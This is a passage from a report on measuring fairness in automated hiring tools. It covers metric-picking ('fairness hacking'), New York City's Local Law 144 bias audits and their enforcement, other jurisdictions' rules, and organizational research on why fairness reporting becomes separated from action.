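*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) combines the two by counting only the part of a gap that sampling noise cannot plausibly explain. Counted this way, about 3 of the 16 percentage points would remain for the group of 50, and almost 15 for the group of 5,000.

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes a method that gives usable estimates for groups of fewer than 25, so analysts don't have to drop small groups or merge them into "other". Himmelreich and colleagues object to metrics that lower the standard of fairness just to make estimation possible. They would test whether the model works well enough for each group rather than equally well for all.

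Results near a threshold can also flip because of how the computer does the arithmetic. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, varied the arithmetic while running the same models on the same records. Small changes reversed no verdict in their planned tests. But when they ran a language model in a compressed 8-bit format, it selected 54% of people instead of 45%, and its selection-rate gap between the sexes fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points, below the limit of 5. At the thresholds fixed beforehand, every verdict that changed had a sampling interval that included the limit, so the data had never settled whether those cases passed or failed.

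### Picking the favorable result

When many analyses are defensible, an analyst can pick one that gives the answer they want. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, compare this to p-hacking, in which scientists try different analyses until one gives a significant result. They distinguish trying many attributes with one fairness metric from trying many metrics with one attribute.

They demonstrated both with AIF360 on a US survey of medical spending, using a model that predicts how much care people use. For race, four of twelve metrics indicated bias against white people, and the other eight indicated bias against Black people.

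The survey also had 134 yes-or-no attributes. The racial gap in true positive rates was 12.1 percentage points, with an interval from 0.3 to 23.8. After a standard correction for testing 134 attributes, the interval included zero. This correction is appropriate when someone searches all the attributes for any gap. But a company that meant to test race could add 133 irrelevant attributes and make a real gap look like chance, so the correction can be trusted only if the attributes were chosen honestly.

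The choice of test data can also make a model look fairer. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) used Fairlearn to train four types of model on Boston mortgage data, aiming for equal selection rates for women and men. They repeated this on ten random splits into training and test data. The table compares the average gap with the gap on the split where logistic regression looked best.

| Type of model | Average gap over ten splits | Gap on the chosen split |
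|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1% | 6.7% |
| Decision tree | 10.6% | 12.8% |
| Random forest | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Support vector machine | 9.0% | 8.4% |

The model that is worst on average looks the fairest on that split. A dishonest company could publish that split on purpose, but a careful team that ran only one split could also report a misleading result without knowing it. A gap measured on one population may also not hold for another. When Black and colleagues trained a logistic regression model in one part of Boston and tested it in another, its gap rose from 8.7% to 30.6%.

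A multiverse analysis measures how much such choices matter by running every reasonable combination of them. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) built 61,440 versions of a model that predicts whether people with low incomes have public health insurance. They used a single metric, Fairlearn's equalized odds difference, which ranges from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). They evaluated each model in 28 ways by varying whether they merged racial minorities into one group, whether they left out some small groups, and whether they tested on everyone or on one of six subsets, such as residents of Los Angeles.

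For 94.51% of the models, the best and worst scores were at least 0.9 apart, and 5.80% of the models scored both 0 and 1. These figures probably overstate how much careful analysts would disagree. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, and Fairlearn returns the largest gap between any two groups, so a handful of people could push the score close to 1. Simson and colleagues also tested leaving out small groups, a choice they strongly discourage. The spread, which comes from a single case, is better evidence of how far a determined analyst could move the score.

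They also varied nine decisions made while building the model. The method of splitting the data into training and test sets, which few teams would consider a fairness decision, accounted for 37.5% of the variation in scores, and its interaction with the decision cutoff accounted for another 31.3%.

Formal work cannot establish how often companies pick favorable results, because the researchers used public or simulated data and did the picking themselves. A published score looks the same whether it was the only one a company calculated or was selected from 28. Only a record of every analysis the company ran would reveal the difference, and companies rarely share one.

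### What an honest report needs

The simplest protection is to make the choices before seeing the results. Meding and Hagendorff recommend fixing the attributes and justifying the metric in advance, and eventually registering the plan publicly, as many scientists do. Zhang and Chu would also specify the survey weights, statistical tests and computing setup in advance. Teams that write new metrics after release, as the recommender practitioners did, can still report the results as exploratory and confirm them on new data.

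Ferrara and colleagues want reports to include every metric tested, but Meding and Hagendorff worry that a long list of contradictory metrics makes fairness seem relative, and prefer metrics that have a justification. A company can satisfy both by naming the deciding metric beforehand, then disclosing the others and explaining why it set them aside.

Running the alternatives takes little computation when the model stays fixed, because only the metric has to be recalculated. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), which concerns social science, recommends planning a multiverse analysis from the start and using it to find the conditions under which a conclusion holds. An impact ratio that stays above 0.8 under every reasonable grouping is much stronger evidence than one that does so under a single grouping. The report should list the range of results across the alternatives separately from sampling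 error, which adds further uncertainty.

Fairlearn calculates confidence intervals to show sampling error only if the user switches them on. The example in its guide produces 68% intervals, which are about half as wide as the usual 95% ones. This matters because practitioners tend to copy tutorial code. The guide also cautions that more resampling cannot fix an unrepresentative dataset.

The report has to state its assumptions about how people entered the data, why the groups might differ, and what the recorded outcome stands for. If the assessment plan also specifies which result would stop a release, later readers can check whether the metric could have changed the company's decision.

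## Bias audits required by law: the evidence from New York and newer rules

A company that chooses its own fairness metric can choose a flattering one, but legislators can prevent this by requiring everyone to use the same calculation. New York City was the first jurisdiction to do this for commercial hiring software. It passed its law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The law requires a yearly bias audit and makes employers publish the results, so researchers can read assessments that companies would normally keep private.

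### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, classify or recommend people for hiring or promotion. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the rule the city adopted in 2023, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

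In practice, the employer decides whether the law covers its tool. If a retailer uses a résumé scorer to reject everyone below a certain score, it needs an audit, but another retailer with the same scorer doesn't need one if it gives the score a weight of 40% and a manager's opinion 60%. Job applicants cannot see these weights and have no formal way to dispute them. The law also doesn't cover software that searches a résumé database or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job.

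An employer that uses a covered tool needs an audit by an independent auditor, though it may rely on an audit that the vendor arranged. The auditor must not have helped to develop or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve or list auditors.

The data should come from real use of the tool. Auditors may pool records from several employers, even if the employers were filling different kinds of jobs. They may use test data if there is too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit, a term the city left to auditors to interpret. They are not allowed to guess applicants' sex or race from names or addresses.

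For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. For a tool that scores people, the auditor instead uses a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the full sample's median. The impact ratio is then the group's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

The city's rule includes a worked example with about 2,570 applicants. Women have an impact ratio of 0.98, and no racial group is below 0.84. Of the 14 combinations of sex and race, only Native American women fall below 0.8. The tool selected 7 of the 17 Native American women, a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The rule lets an auditor omit the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. These 17 women make up 0.7%, so an auditor could leave out the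 only ratio below 0.8 in the city's own example. The published summary would still have to give the group's size and selection rate and justify the omission, so a reader could calculate the ratio.

Employers must post a summary of the audit on their website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the figures for each category and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. They must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

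Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. In another of the city's examples, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Three of the 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of the 16 Hispanic men, which gives the women an impact ratio of 0.33. The employer can publish this figure and keep using the tool under the law. The city's 2023 guidance confirms that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, but a different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, handles those complaints.

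### How the median can hide a gap

New York City first proposed comparing the groups' average scores, then switched to comparing the share of each group scoring above the median. Both measures can miss a large disparity among the highest scorers, who are often the only people an employer interviews.

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 100 | 40 | 10 |
| 60 to 79 | 10 | 40 |
| Below 60 | 50 | 50 |

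The 100 candidates who score 60 or more, out of 200, are above the median. Each group has a scoring rate of 50%, so the impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only candidates who score at least 80, it interviews 40% of group A and 10% of group B, a ratio of 0.25. The official measure matches the employer's decisions only if the employer advances the top half.

In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) tested how often conclusions under the four-fifths rule change when the median score is used instead of the real cut-off. They used data on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company, whose ten models scored people from 0 to 100 with a cut-off of 50. They compared results by sex and by ethnicity for each model, for a total of 20 comparisons. The median and the real cut-off led to different conclusions in four of these, and in three of those four the median missed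 a disparity that the cut-off revealed.

The two measures agreed in 16 of 20 comparisons, but the company used a cut-off in the middle of the scale, where they are more likely to agree. For an employer that interviews only the top 5%, the measures could differ much more. Filippi and colleagues propose averaging the impact ratio over all possible cut-offs. Their arithmetic is sound, but they work for Holistic AI, which sells bias audits and might benefit from a more complicated requirement. A simpler remedy would be to calculate the ratio at the cut-off each employer uses.

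### Why so few employers published an audit

In Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students posing as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The researchers could not tell from these numbers how many employers had broken the law. If they found no audit on an employer's website, the employer may not use a hiring algorithm, or may have decided that the law does not cover the one it has. It may also have hidden the report in an obscure part of the site, or commissioned an audit and kept the results private. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

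Some employers may have stopped using AI hiring tools. According to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, some in the city avoided them altogether even though nobody was enforcing the law. This is an effect of the law, but it counts as model change only if a measured gap between groups prompted it. Applicants may not benefit, since no law requires employers to disclose how their human recruiters treat different groups.

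Employers with bad audit results have a financial reason not to publish them. Wright and colleagues calculate that a year of violations would cost at most $547,500, while a discrimination case can cost far more, and a published impact ratio could help start one. The tools in published audits may therefore be fairer than those in audits that employers withheld.

Groves and colleagues (2024) examined auditors' experiences under the law and analyzed public comments on the city's draft rules. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports in its summary of that study that auditors said they had trouble getting the data they needed and worried that vague rules would let bad actors pick favorable results. This evidence explains how weak audits can happen, but interviews cannot show how many audits are weak.

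### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues searched for every audit published under New York City's law between July 2023 and early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one position. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with Wright and colleagues' finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.8. Their 13 distinct reports contained 386 ratios, or about 30 each, so the average report had about one low ratio. Employers did publish some unfavorable figures, though with so many small groups a few low ratios will occur by chance.

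All the ratios below 0.8 involved race, either alone or combined with sex. An audit by sex alone would have found none of them, so the requirement to check race and its intersections with sex made a difference.

Missing data make the ratios much less certain than they look. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several more people were missing from the calculations than included. The city's own example shows how much this can matter. The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.84, but there were also 250 people whose race or sex was unknown. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected every one, the selection rate would be

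170 ÷ (390 + 250) = 27%,

and the ratio would fall to 0.51. If the tool selected all 250, the ratio would rise to 1.27.

When Gerchick and colleagues made the same calculation for the real audits, they found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same racial and sex makeup as the others, the figure fell to 28%. The city forbids auditors to guess race, which avoids the errors that guessing introduces but means that many audits leave out a large share of the applicants.

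Auditors also had some discretion in calculating the metric, even though the law fixed it. The rule requires dividing each group's selection rate by the highest rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Suppose three groups have selection rates of 60%, 50% and 40%, and the first group is very small. An auditor who excludes the small group from the comparison reports 0.80 for the third group, while one who includes it reports 0.67.

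About 16% of the reports used test data, and an employer could post some of these without learning anything about its tool. In some cases, the auditors produced the scores with a random number generator. Such scores don't depend on race or sex, so the ratios for large groups are close to 1 whatever the real tool does. In another case, the test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

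JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools made by HireVue, a hiring-software company, and these audits seemed to include some of the same pooled results. This may be legal, since the rule allows employers to share an audit. But a JetBlue applicant who reads the report cannot tell how JetBlue's own use of the tool affected anyone. Most audits also did not identify the job.

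### Fair overall, unequal in particular jobs

Pooling can also hide a disparity by averaging it away. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million applications that 156 employers had screened with algorithms from one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model recommended those who played more like the employer's current staff than like random players. The researchers, from Stanford and two other universities, had the model's recommendation for every application.

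Across all jobs, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. The ratios for the other racial groups were also above 0.8. Pymetrics researchers had reached the same conclusion in an earlier analysis.

US guidelines on employment discrimination assess each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues did the same. They looked for positions where a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. After they corrected for the number of tests, 82 of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants met both conditions. Black applicants sent 26% of their applications to positions with adverse impact against them, and Asian applicants sent 15%.

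In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Bana explains the pattern to Dunham (2026) with the example of a model that favors a group for warehouse jobs and disfavors it for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each type of job. The model recommends 60 Black and 40 white applicants for warehouse jobs, and 30 Black and 50 white applicants for finance jobs. Overall, it recommends 90 of 200 applicants from each group, so the ratio of Black to white selection rates is 1, but for finance jobs the ratio is 0.6.

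The study did not test an audit under Local Law 144, despite the headline of Dunham's article. Its data end in December 2022, before the city started enforcing the law, and about 60% of applicants had not reported their race. Still, the city's rules allow an auditor to pool different jobs, so a New York audit could hide a disparity in the same way.

To prevent such disparities, the vendor had also tried to remove bias from each model before release. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers had confirmed that the seven models they inspected were trained under a constraint to avoid adverse impact. Such mitigation can succeed on the data a company has during development and still leave a gap among later applicants. To detect that gap, a company has to measure again for each job after release.

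### Two complaints in two years

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly in response to complaints. In June 2025, its commissioner at the time told the City Council that the department was not expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law. She also said there had been few complaints and described an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

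The New York State Comptroller reviewed enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings on December 2, 2025. The department had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools, according to Hoodline (2026). This low number is weak evidence that employers obey the law, because applicants seldom know that an algorithm has scored them. Complaining was also difficult. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. The hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

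The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and the publication of results. One company could account for several potential violations, so the figure does not mean that 17 of the 32 broke the law. The comparison shows that the department missed likely faults in the audits it reviewed. It does not show how many employers failed to publish a required audit, because the department took the 32 names from researchers' lists and all of those companies had published one.

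In its reply, the department denied there was evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, a firm that carries out bias audits. The department agreed to train staff, track complaints and ask the city's technology office for help. But it would not set up a process to look for violations without a complaint, or study why complaints were so rare. The improvements will do little about employers that decide the law does not apply to them, because their applicants cannot see anything to complain about.

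The department has since become more aggressive in its enforcement overall. Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official, became commissioner in January 2026, and the mayor has given the department more money and staff. The early cases described in Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) concern matters such as delivery workers' pay and employment agencies that charged job seekers illegal fees. One agency had to pay more than $2.2 million in penalties. None of the cases involved Local Law 144, but WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies in November to list their automated hiring tools to prepare for closer scrutiny.

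New York City Council members have proposed an office that would take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement, and the council has ordered a study of how hiring algorithms and similar tools affect employees. In October 2026, Levine outlined a strategy that emphasizes enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

### Did the law narrow what companies measure?

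Nearly all the audits that Gerchick and colleagues read covered only the sex and race categories that the law requires, and not age, disability or pregnancy. Groves and colleagues say the law leaves those out partly because of industry lobbying. The law also doesn't require audits to compare error rates, which can differ widely between groups even when the impact ratio is 1.0.

An impact ratio also doesn't measure whether a tool can identify good employees. Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question for any screening device under civil rights law is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

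The evidence shows that employers rarely publish more than the minimum calculations the law requires, although auditors can add others, such as error rates or results by age. It is harder to show that the law caused companies to measure less, because there is no comparable set of public audits from before 2023 and companies may run other tests without publishing them.

A minimum requirement also has advantages. Without the law, researchers would not have had 116 audits to examine, and intersectional ratios would probably have been even rarer. The law created work for independent auditors, although three firms produced more than half of the reports. Because the rule specifies what a summary must contain, the Comptroller's staff could identify possible violations from documents alone, which would have been much harder under a general instruction to "test for bias."

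The case for Local Law 144 is weakest on what happens after the audit. If a low impact ratio has no consequence under the law, pressure to respond has to come from discrimination law. Burrows writes that the Trump administration is attacking the federal rules on disparate impact, which cover practices that put a group at an unfair disadvantage even if nobody intended it. Private lawsuits continue. In one, Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, is suing the software company Workday after more than 100 rejections by employers that used its tools. According to Dunham, the judge has ruled that Workday can count as an employer under federal discrimination law. The ruling matters because Local Law 144 places no duty on vendors, who are often the only ones able to change a model.

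No one has yet used the published audits to show that a low ratio led to a change in the tool, and such a change would be hard to recognize from these documents. Gerchick and colleagues tried to compare reports across years, but only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a successor in 2024, and some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones. The reports often gave no version number for the tool, so a higher ratio could mean a better model, different applicants or another way of pooling the data. Several employers had also replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address.

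### Rules that leave the metric open

Unlike New York's Local Law 144, the European Union's AI Act requires developers to act on bias, but it names no fairness metric and no acceptable gap between groups. The Act classes software for recruiting and promoting people as high-risk. Developers of this software must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. Under strict conditions, they may use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to find and correct bias, which could reduce the problem of missing group labels.

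Technical standards may end up determining the choice of metric. A draft European standard on managing bias in AI systems, prEN 18283, is intended to turn the EU AI Act's general duty on bias into more specific measures and requirements. Companies tend to follow such standards because this can help them show that they comply with the law. If the standard offers a short list of metrics, European companies may treat the list as complete, much as New York employers have kept to the city's minimum. If it leaves the choice to each company, a developer can again pick the metric that makes its model look best. The Act's duties on hiring tools were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

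Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, also did not specify which fairness metric to use. It required both developers and the companies using their tools to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The act was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it before then.

California's employment regulations on automated decision systems, in force since October 2025, make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in discrimination claims. The quality and scope of the tests matter, as does the employer's response to the results. The regulations do not prescribe an audit or a ratio. State regulators have been paying closer attention to hiring software, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

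This changes the advice a cautious lawyer might give. A disparity that an employer measured and ignored can still count against it. But in California an employer can also face questions about why it never measured, and one that found a disparity and changed its tool can show the court that it did so.

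## Organizational research on why reporting separates from action

An employer in New York City can publish an impact ratio of 0.33 and continue using the same hiring tool. Since the 1970s, organizational researchers have tried to explain why companies, schools and hospitals keep procedures that have so little effect. Most of their theories predate fairness toolkits, but they explain how a company can measure a disparity accurately without acting on it.

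### Procedures that earn trust

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organizations adopt formal procedures partly because the public, the courts and other important outsiders regard them as what a responsible organization does. Using an accepted technique, they write, "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence". An organization with the expected procedures gains legitimacy, which brings resources and a better chance of survival whether or not the procedures work. Meyer and Rowan doubted the usual explanation at the time, that formal procedures coordinate work, because earlier researchers had found organizations that broke their own rules and left decisions unimplemented.

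General rules often fit particular work badly, and close inspection would expose the mismatch. Organizations therefore keep the formal procedure, let staff do the work in their own way, and avoid checking the work against the procedure, a practice called decoupling. According to Meyer and Rowan, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates, and schools play down measures of achievement. Outsiders cooperate because they also prefer to assume that everyone is acting competently and in good faith.

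Decoupling is most likely where outsiders can't easily judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car much more easily than what a school has taught someone. A model's fairness is also hard to judge, because rejected applicants can't see how the model scored everyone else, and the same decisions can satisfy equalized odds but fail the four-fifths rule. A customer who can't tell whether a model is fair may settle for knowing that the vendor ran Fairlearn.

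Reporting can become separated from action without bad faith. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Firms under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a firm responded locally, without coordination, the gap could be deliberate or unplanned. A fairness report might unintentionally become a ritual if the legal team writes the requirement, the data scientists fill in the numbers, and each group assumes the other will deal with a bad result.

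In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1999, first published in 1997), Power argues that people expect more from audits than auditors can deliver, and that audits impose their own values on the organizations they examine, often with harmful side effects. For example, an employer expecting a bias audit might replace an interview panel's written notes with a numerical score because scores are easier to audit. The audit would then have changed hiring without anyone having found a disparity.

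*Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) lists three weaknesses that critics have pointed out in this theory: a focus on the United Kingdom, a tendency to select cases that already showed the predicted outcome, and no account of the mechanism that keeps the effects going. Research on fairness reports can easily repeat the second mistake. Someone who studies only companies that don't act on their reports cannot learn how they differ from companies that do.

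### Policies that nobody follows and policies that do not work

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, divide decoupling into two kinds. In policy–practice decoupling, an organization has a policy but does not carry it out. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, call this the "classic" notion. In means–ends decoupling, the organization carries out the policy, but this does little to achieve the policy's goal. Bromley and Powell think the second kind has become more common and more consequential, because growing demands for transparency push organizations to do what their policies say.

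A lender's fairness policy might require a Fairlearn report before every release and forbid releasing any model with an impact ratio below 0.8. If a team releases its model in March and runs Fairlearn in April to complete the file, this is policy–practice decoupling. The report is also a ritual, because it could not have affected the release.

Another team might follow the same policy. Its first model has a ratio of 0.70, so the team adjusts the thresholds until the model recommends 50% of group A and 42% of group B, a ratio of 0.84. Loan officers, who make the final decisions, then approve everyone the model recommends from group A but turn down a quarter of those it recommends from group B. The lender therefore approves 50% of group A and 31.5% of group B, a ratio of 0.63. This is an example of means–ends decoupling, because the team acted on the metric by stopping a release and changing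 the model, but the policy still did not achieve equal access to loans.

Means–ends decoupling and ritual reporting coincide when a policy requires only a report. The New York employer that accurately publishes its impact ratio of 0.33 has met Local Law 144's audit requirements, so a researcher who checked only for compliance would find nothing wrong.

The remedy depends on the kind of failure. A manager can make the first team run its report on time. The second team needs to measure final approvals as well as the model's recommendations, and better enforcement of the existing policy would not lead it to do that. The New York employer needs a reason to respond to the number it publishes.

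Under Meyer and Rowan's theory, companies would avoid collecting figures that could embarrass them, while Bromley and Powell expect companies to monitor a great deal, even where nobody knows whether the activity serves its goal. Bromley and Powell say this leads to more complicated internal structures, perpetual reform, and the diversion of resources from core goals. A fairness team that spends every year replacing its dashboard would be an example of perpetual reform.

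### When a court accepts the procedure as proof

A company has another reason to keep an ineffective procedure if judges treat it as evidence of good conduct. The sociologist and law professor Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The law on discrimination was ambiguous, so employers set up equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and antidiscrimination policies to show that they took the law seriously. Many gave the offices no real authority to change discriminatory decisions.

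Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) found in *When organizations rule* that these structures became symbols of compliance, first within organizations and later in the courts. They call this process legal endogeneity. Courts end up taking their idea of compliance from the employers the law is supposed to regulate.

Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, analyzed 989 opinions in federal employment discrimination cases from 1967 to 1999. They recorded each time a judge treated a policy or office as evidence against discrimination without examining whether it worked, and tested whether this affected who won. Employees won at least a partial victory in 43% of the cases. For each policy or office a judge accepted unexamined, the employee's odds of winning were about two thirds lower, after controlling for the judge's politics, the type of claim and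 other factors. That would reduce an otherwise 50% chance of winning to about 25%.

A structure that the judge had not examined helped the employer almost as much as one the judge had examined and found adequate. Judges accepted nearly twice as many structures without examining them as they examined and approved. The share of district court opinions in which a judge accepted at least one structure without examining it rose from 20–30% in the 1970s and 1980s to more than 35% by 1999.

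Written opinions can't show whether a structure persuaded the judge or only justified a decision already made. Krieger and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that such justification fully explains the association. The association was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favor employees. It also held in rulings on employers' requests to end a case before trial, in which judges may not draw inferences against the employee.

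The cases predate fairness toolkits, so they don't directly show how a court would treat a Fairlearn report. But if judges credited such reports in the same way, a company could get much of the legal benefit without acting on any of the results. California's employment regulations guard against this by treating the quality of the testing and the employer's response as relevant, neither of which deferential judges examined.

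Krieger and colleagues summarize earlier research by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, who found that the number of women and minority managers rose where employers had concrete goals and someone held them accountable, as in agreements with the federal government that set timetables for hiring and promotion. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programs had little effect. A fairness report with no threshold and nobody responsible for the result is more like the training than the timetables.

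### Signs that a report is a ritual

Nobody can directly observe whether a metric could have changed a decision, because the change did not happen, but the theories suggest what to look for in a company's records.

| Sign of ritual reporting | Evidence in the records | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The team chose the metric because it was available | The file gives no reason for the choice, or only that the metric was the tool's default | The default happens to suit the case |
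| Nobody set a threshold beforehand | The plan contains no limit, or someone added one after the first results | The team was exploring and had no hypothesis to test |
| Nobody owns a failing result | The plan names no one who must respond, or names someone who cannot delay a release | The team is small and everyone knows who decides |
| No launch has ever depended on a result | Years of reports, with no delay, restriction or withdrawal | Every model passed, or teams fixed the gaps before the formal report |

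A metric chosen for convenience is the weakest sign that reporting has separated from action. It fits Meyer and Rowan's account, in which using the accepted technique matters more than its results. But, like the checkbox habit that Balayn and colleagues observed, it mainly shows how carefully the analyst worked, and a company can still stop a release because of a careless analyst's number.

A missing threshold is more serious because it lets managers decide what counts as a problem after they know what fixing it would involve. But adding a threshold helps little if no one enforces it. If nobody with power over the release has to read the report, even a well-chosen metric and a strict limit can't affect the release. The lack of an owner is therefore stronger evidence of ritual than a problem with the metric or the threshold.

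The launch history is the only sign based on what the company did when it had results, but interpreting it requires many assessments. If one model in ten has a gap large enough to stop a release, a company has a 59% chance of finding no such gap in its first five models and a 4% chance of finding none in 30. A record of 30 assessments without a delay suggests that the models are unusually good, that the tests are weak, that teams fix problems beforehand, or that failing doesn't affect release.

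Outsiders can rarely check whether a company acts on its fairness metrics. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) observe that technology companies seldom talk about products they decided not to launch. A company may therefore appear never to act on its metrics even if it has abandoned several products because of them.

### Launch dates, targets and promotion

Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people at established companies with more than 1,000 employees and sizeable offices in California, and drew on fieldwork in the industry. They call people responsible for ethics "ethics owners", because in corporate language the owner of a project oversees it across departments. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences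 and webinars.

The responsible-AI workers in the study by Ali and colleagues mostly found product teams agreeable, but they ran into difficulties when a recommendation threatened to delay a launch. Company leaders set launch dates with investors' expectations in mind, and product managers controlled the time and money for relabeling data or running a fairness evaluation. Teams often consulted the responsible-AI staff only after they had trained a model, when changes were hardest to make. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice president would support the team in obstructing a colleague's launch.

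A manager who lets the team exist but will not support it in a dispute gives it very little authority. A senior leader in a research division told Metcalf and colleagues that employees would not follow an ethics process that slowed them down and added no value, "because they don't have to". Outside auditors have a similar problem. Ali and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Costanza-Chock and others, in which 80% of the auditors surveyed had at some point made recommendations that nobody implemented.

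Employees also had career reasons to put fairness second. Companies judged teams by "North Star" metrics, their main measures of success, such as revenue or monthly users. Promotions depended on contributing to these metrics. One trust-and-safety worker had been told that everything would change if the chief executive ever made fairness one of them. At the meetings of ethics owners that Metcalf and colleagues attended, people nearly always discussed how to get some measure of ethics into annual personnel reviews.

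Fairness workers also faced a higher standard of proof. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving engagement alone than by limiting it, but never saw evidence that concrete. The value of a feature that raises engagement appears in the next quarter's figures, whereas the benefit of preventing harm is avoiding something that might have happened later. Some product teams also assumed that any fairness measure would make their model less accurate, though the trust-and-safety worker had not seen this happen.

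Engineers tended to treat fairness as one more target to meet. When one interviewee recommended fairness toolkits to them, they replied, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" Often neither the law nor the company specified one. The question was reasonable, since an engineer needs to know when a task is finished, but it shows how teams can come to apply a ratio such as 0.8 to products for which nobody has justified it.

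These pressures help explain why engineers with the power to change a model, like the recommender engineers interviewed by Yan and colleagues, spend so little time on fairness. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020), an interview study of practitioners at major companies that develop or use AI, also describes misaligned incentives and a lack of accountability.

Another explanation, from Metcalf and colleagues, is that Silicon Valley companies assume that technology can solve social problems, that the most talented people should solve them, and that the market will reward the best solutions. A free fairness library fits all three beliefs because engineers can apply a technical fix themselves at little cost. Metcalf and colleagues warn that code packages and checklists may create an "illusion of completion", in which running the procedure seems to settle the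 ethical question.

The interviews give some support to both theories of decoupling. As Bromley and Powell would expect, companies pressed responsible-AI staff to invent metrics for goals that may not be measurable. The interviews also fit Meyer and Rowan's 1977 prediction that decoupled organizations place a high value on getting along with other people. Most interviewees who discussed formal ethics review said their companies had none, and their success depended on tact. One worked out who had the most influence on a product team before presenting results. Another had to judge how often she could message engineers without annoying them.

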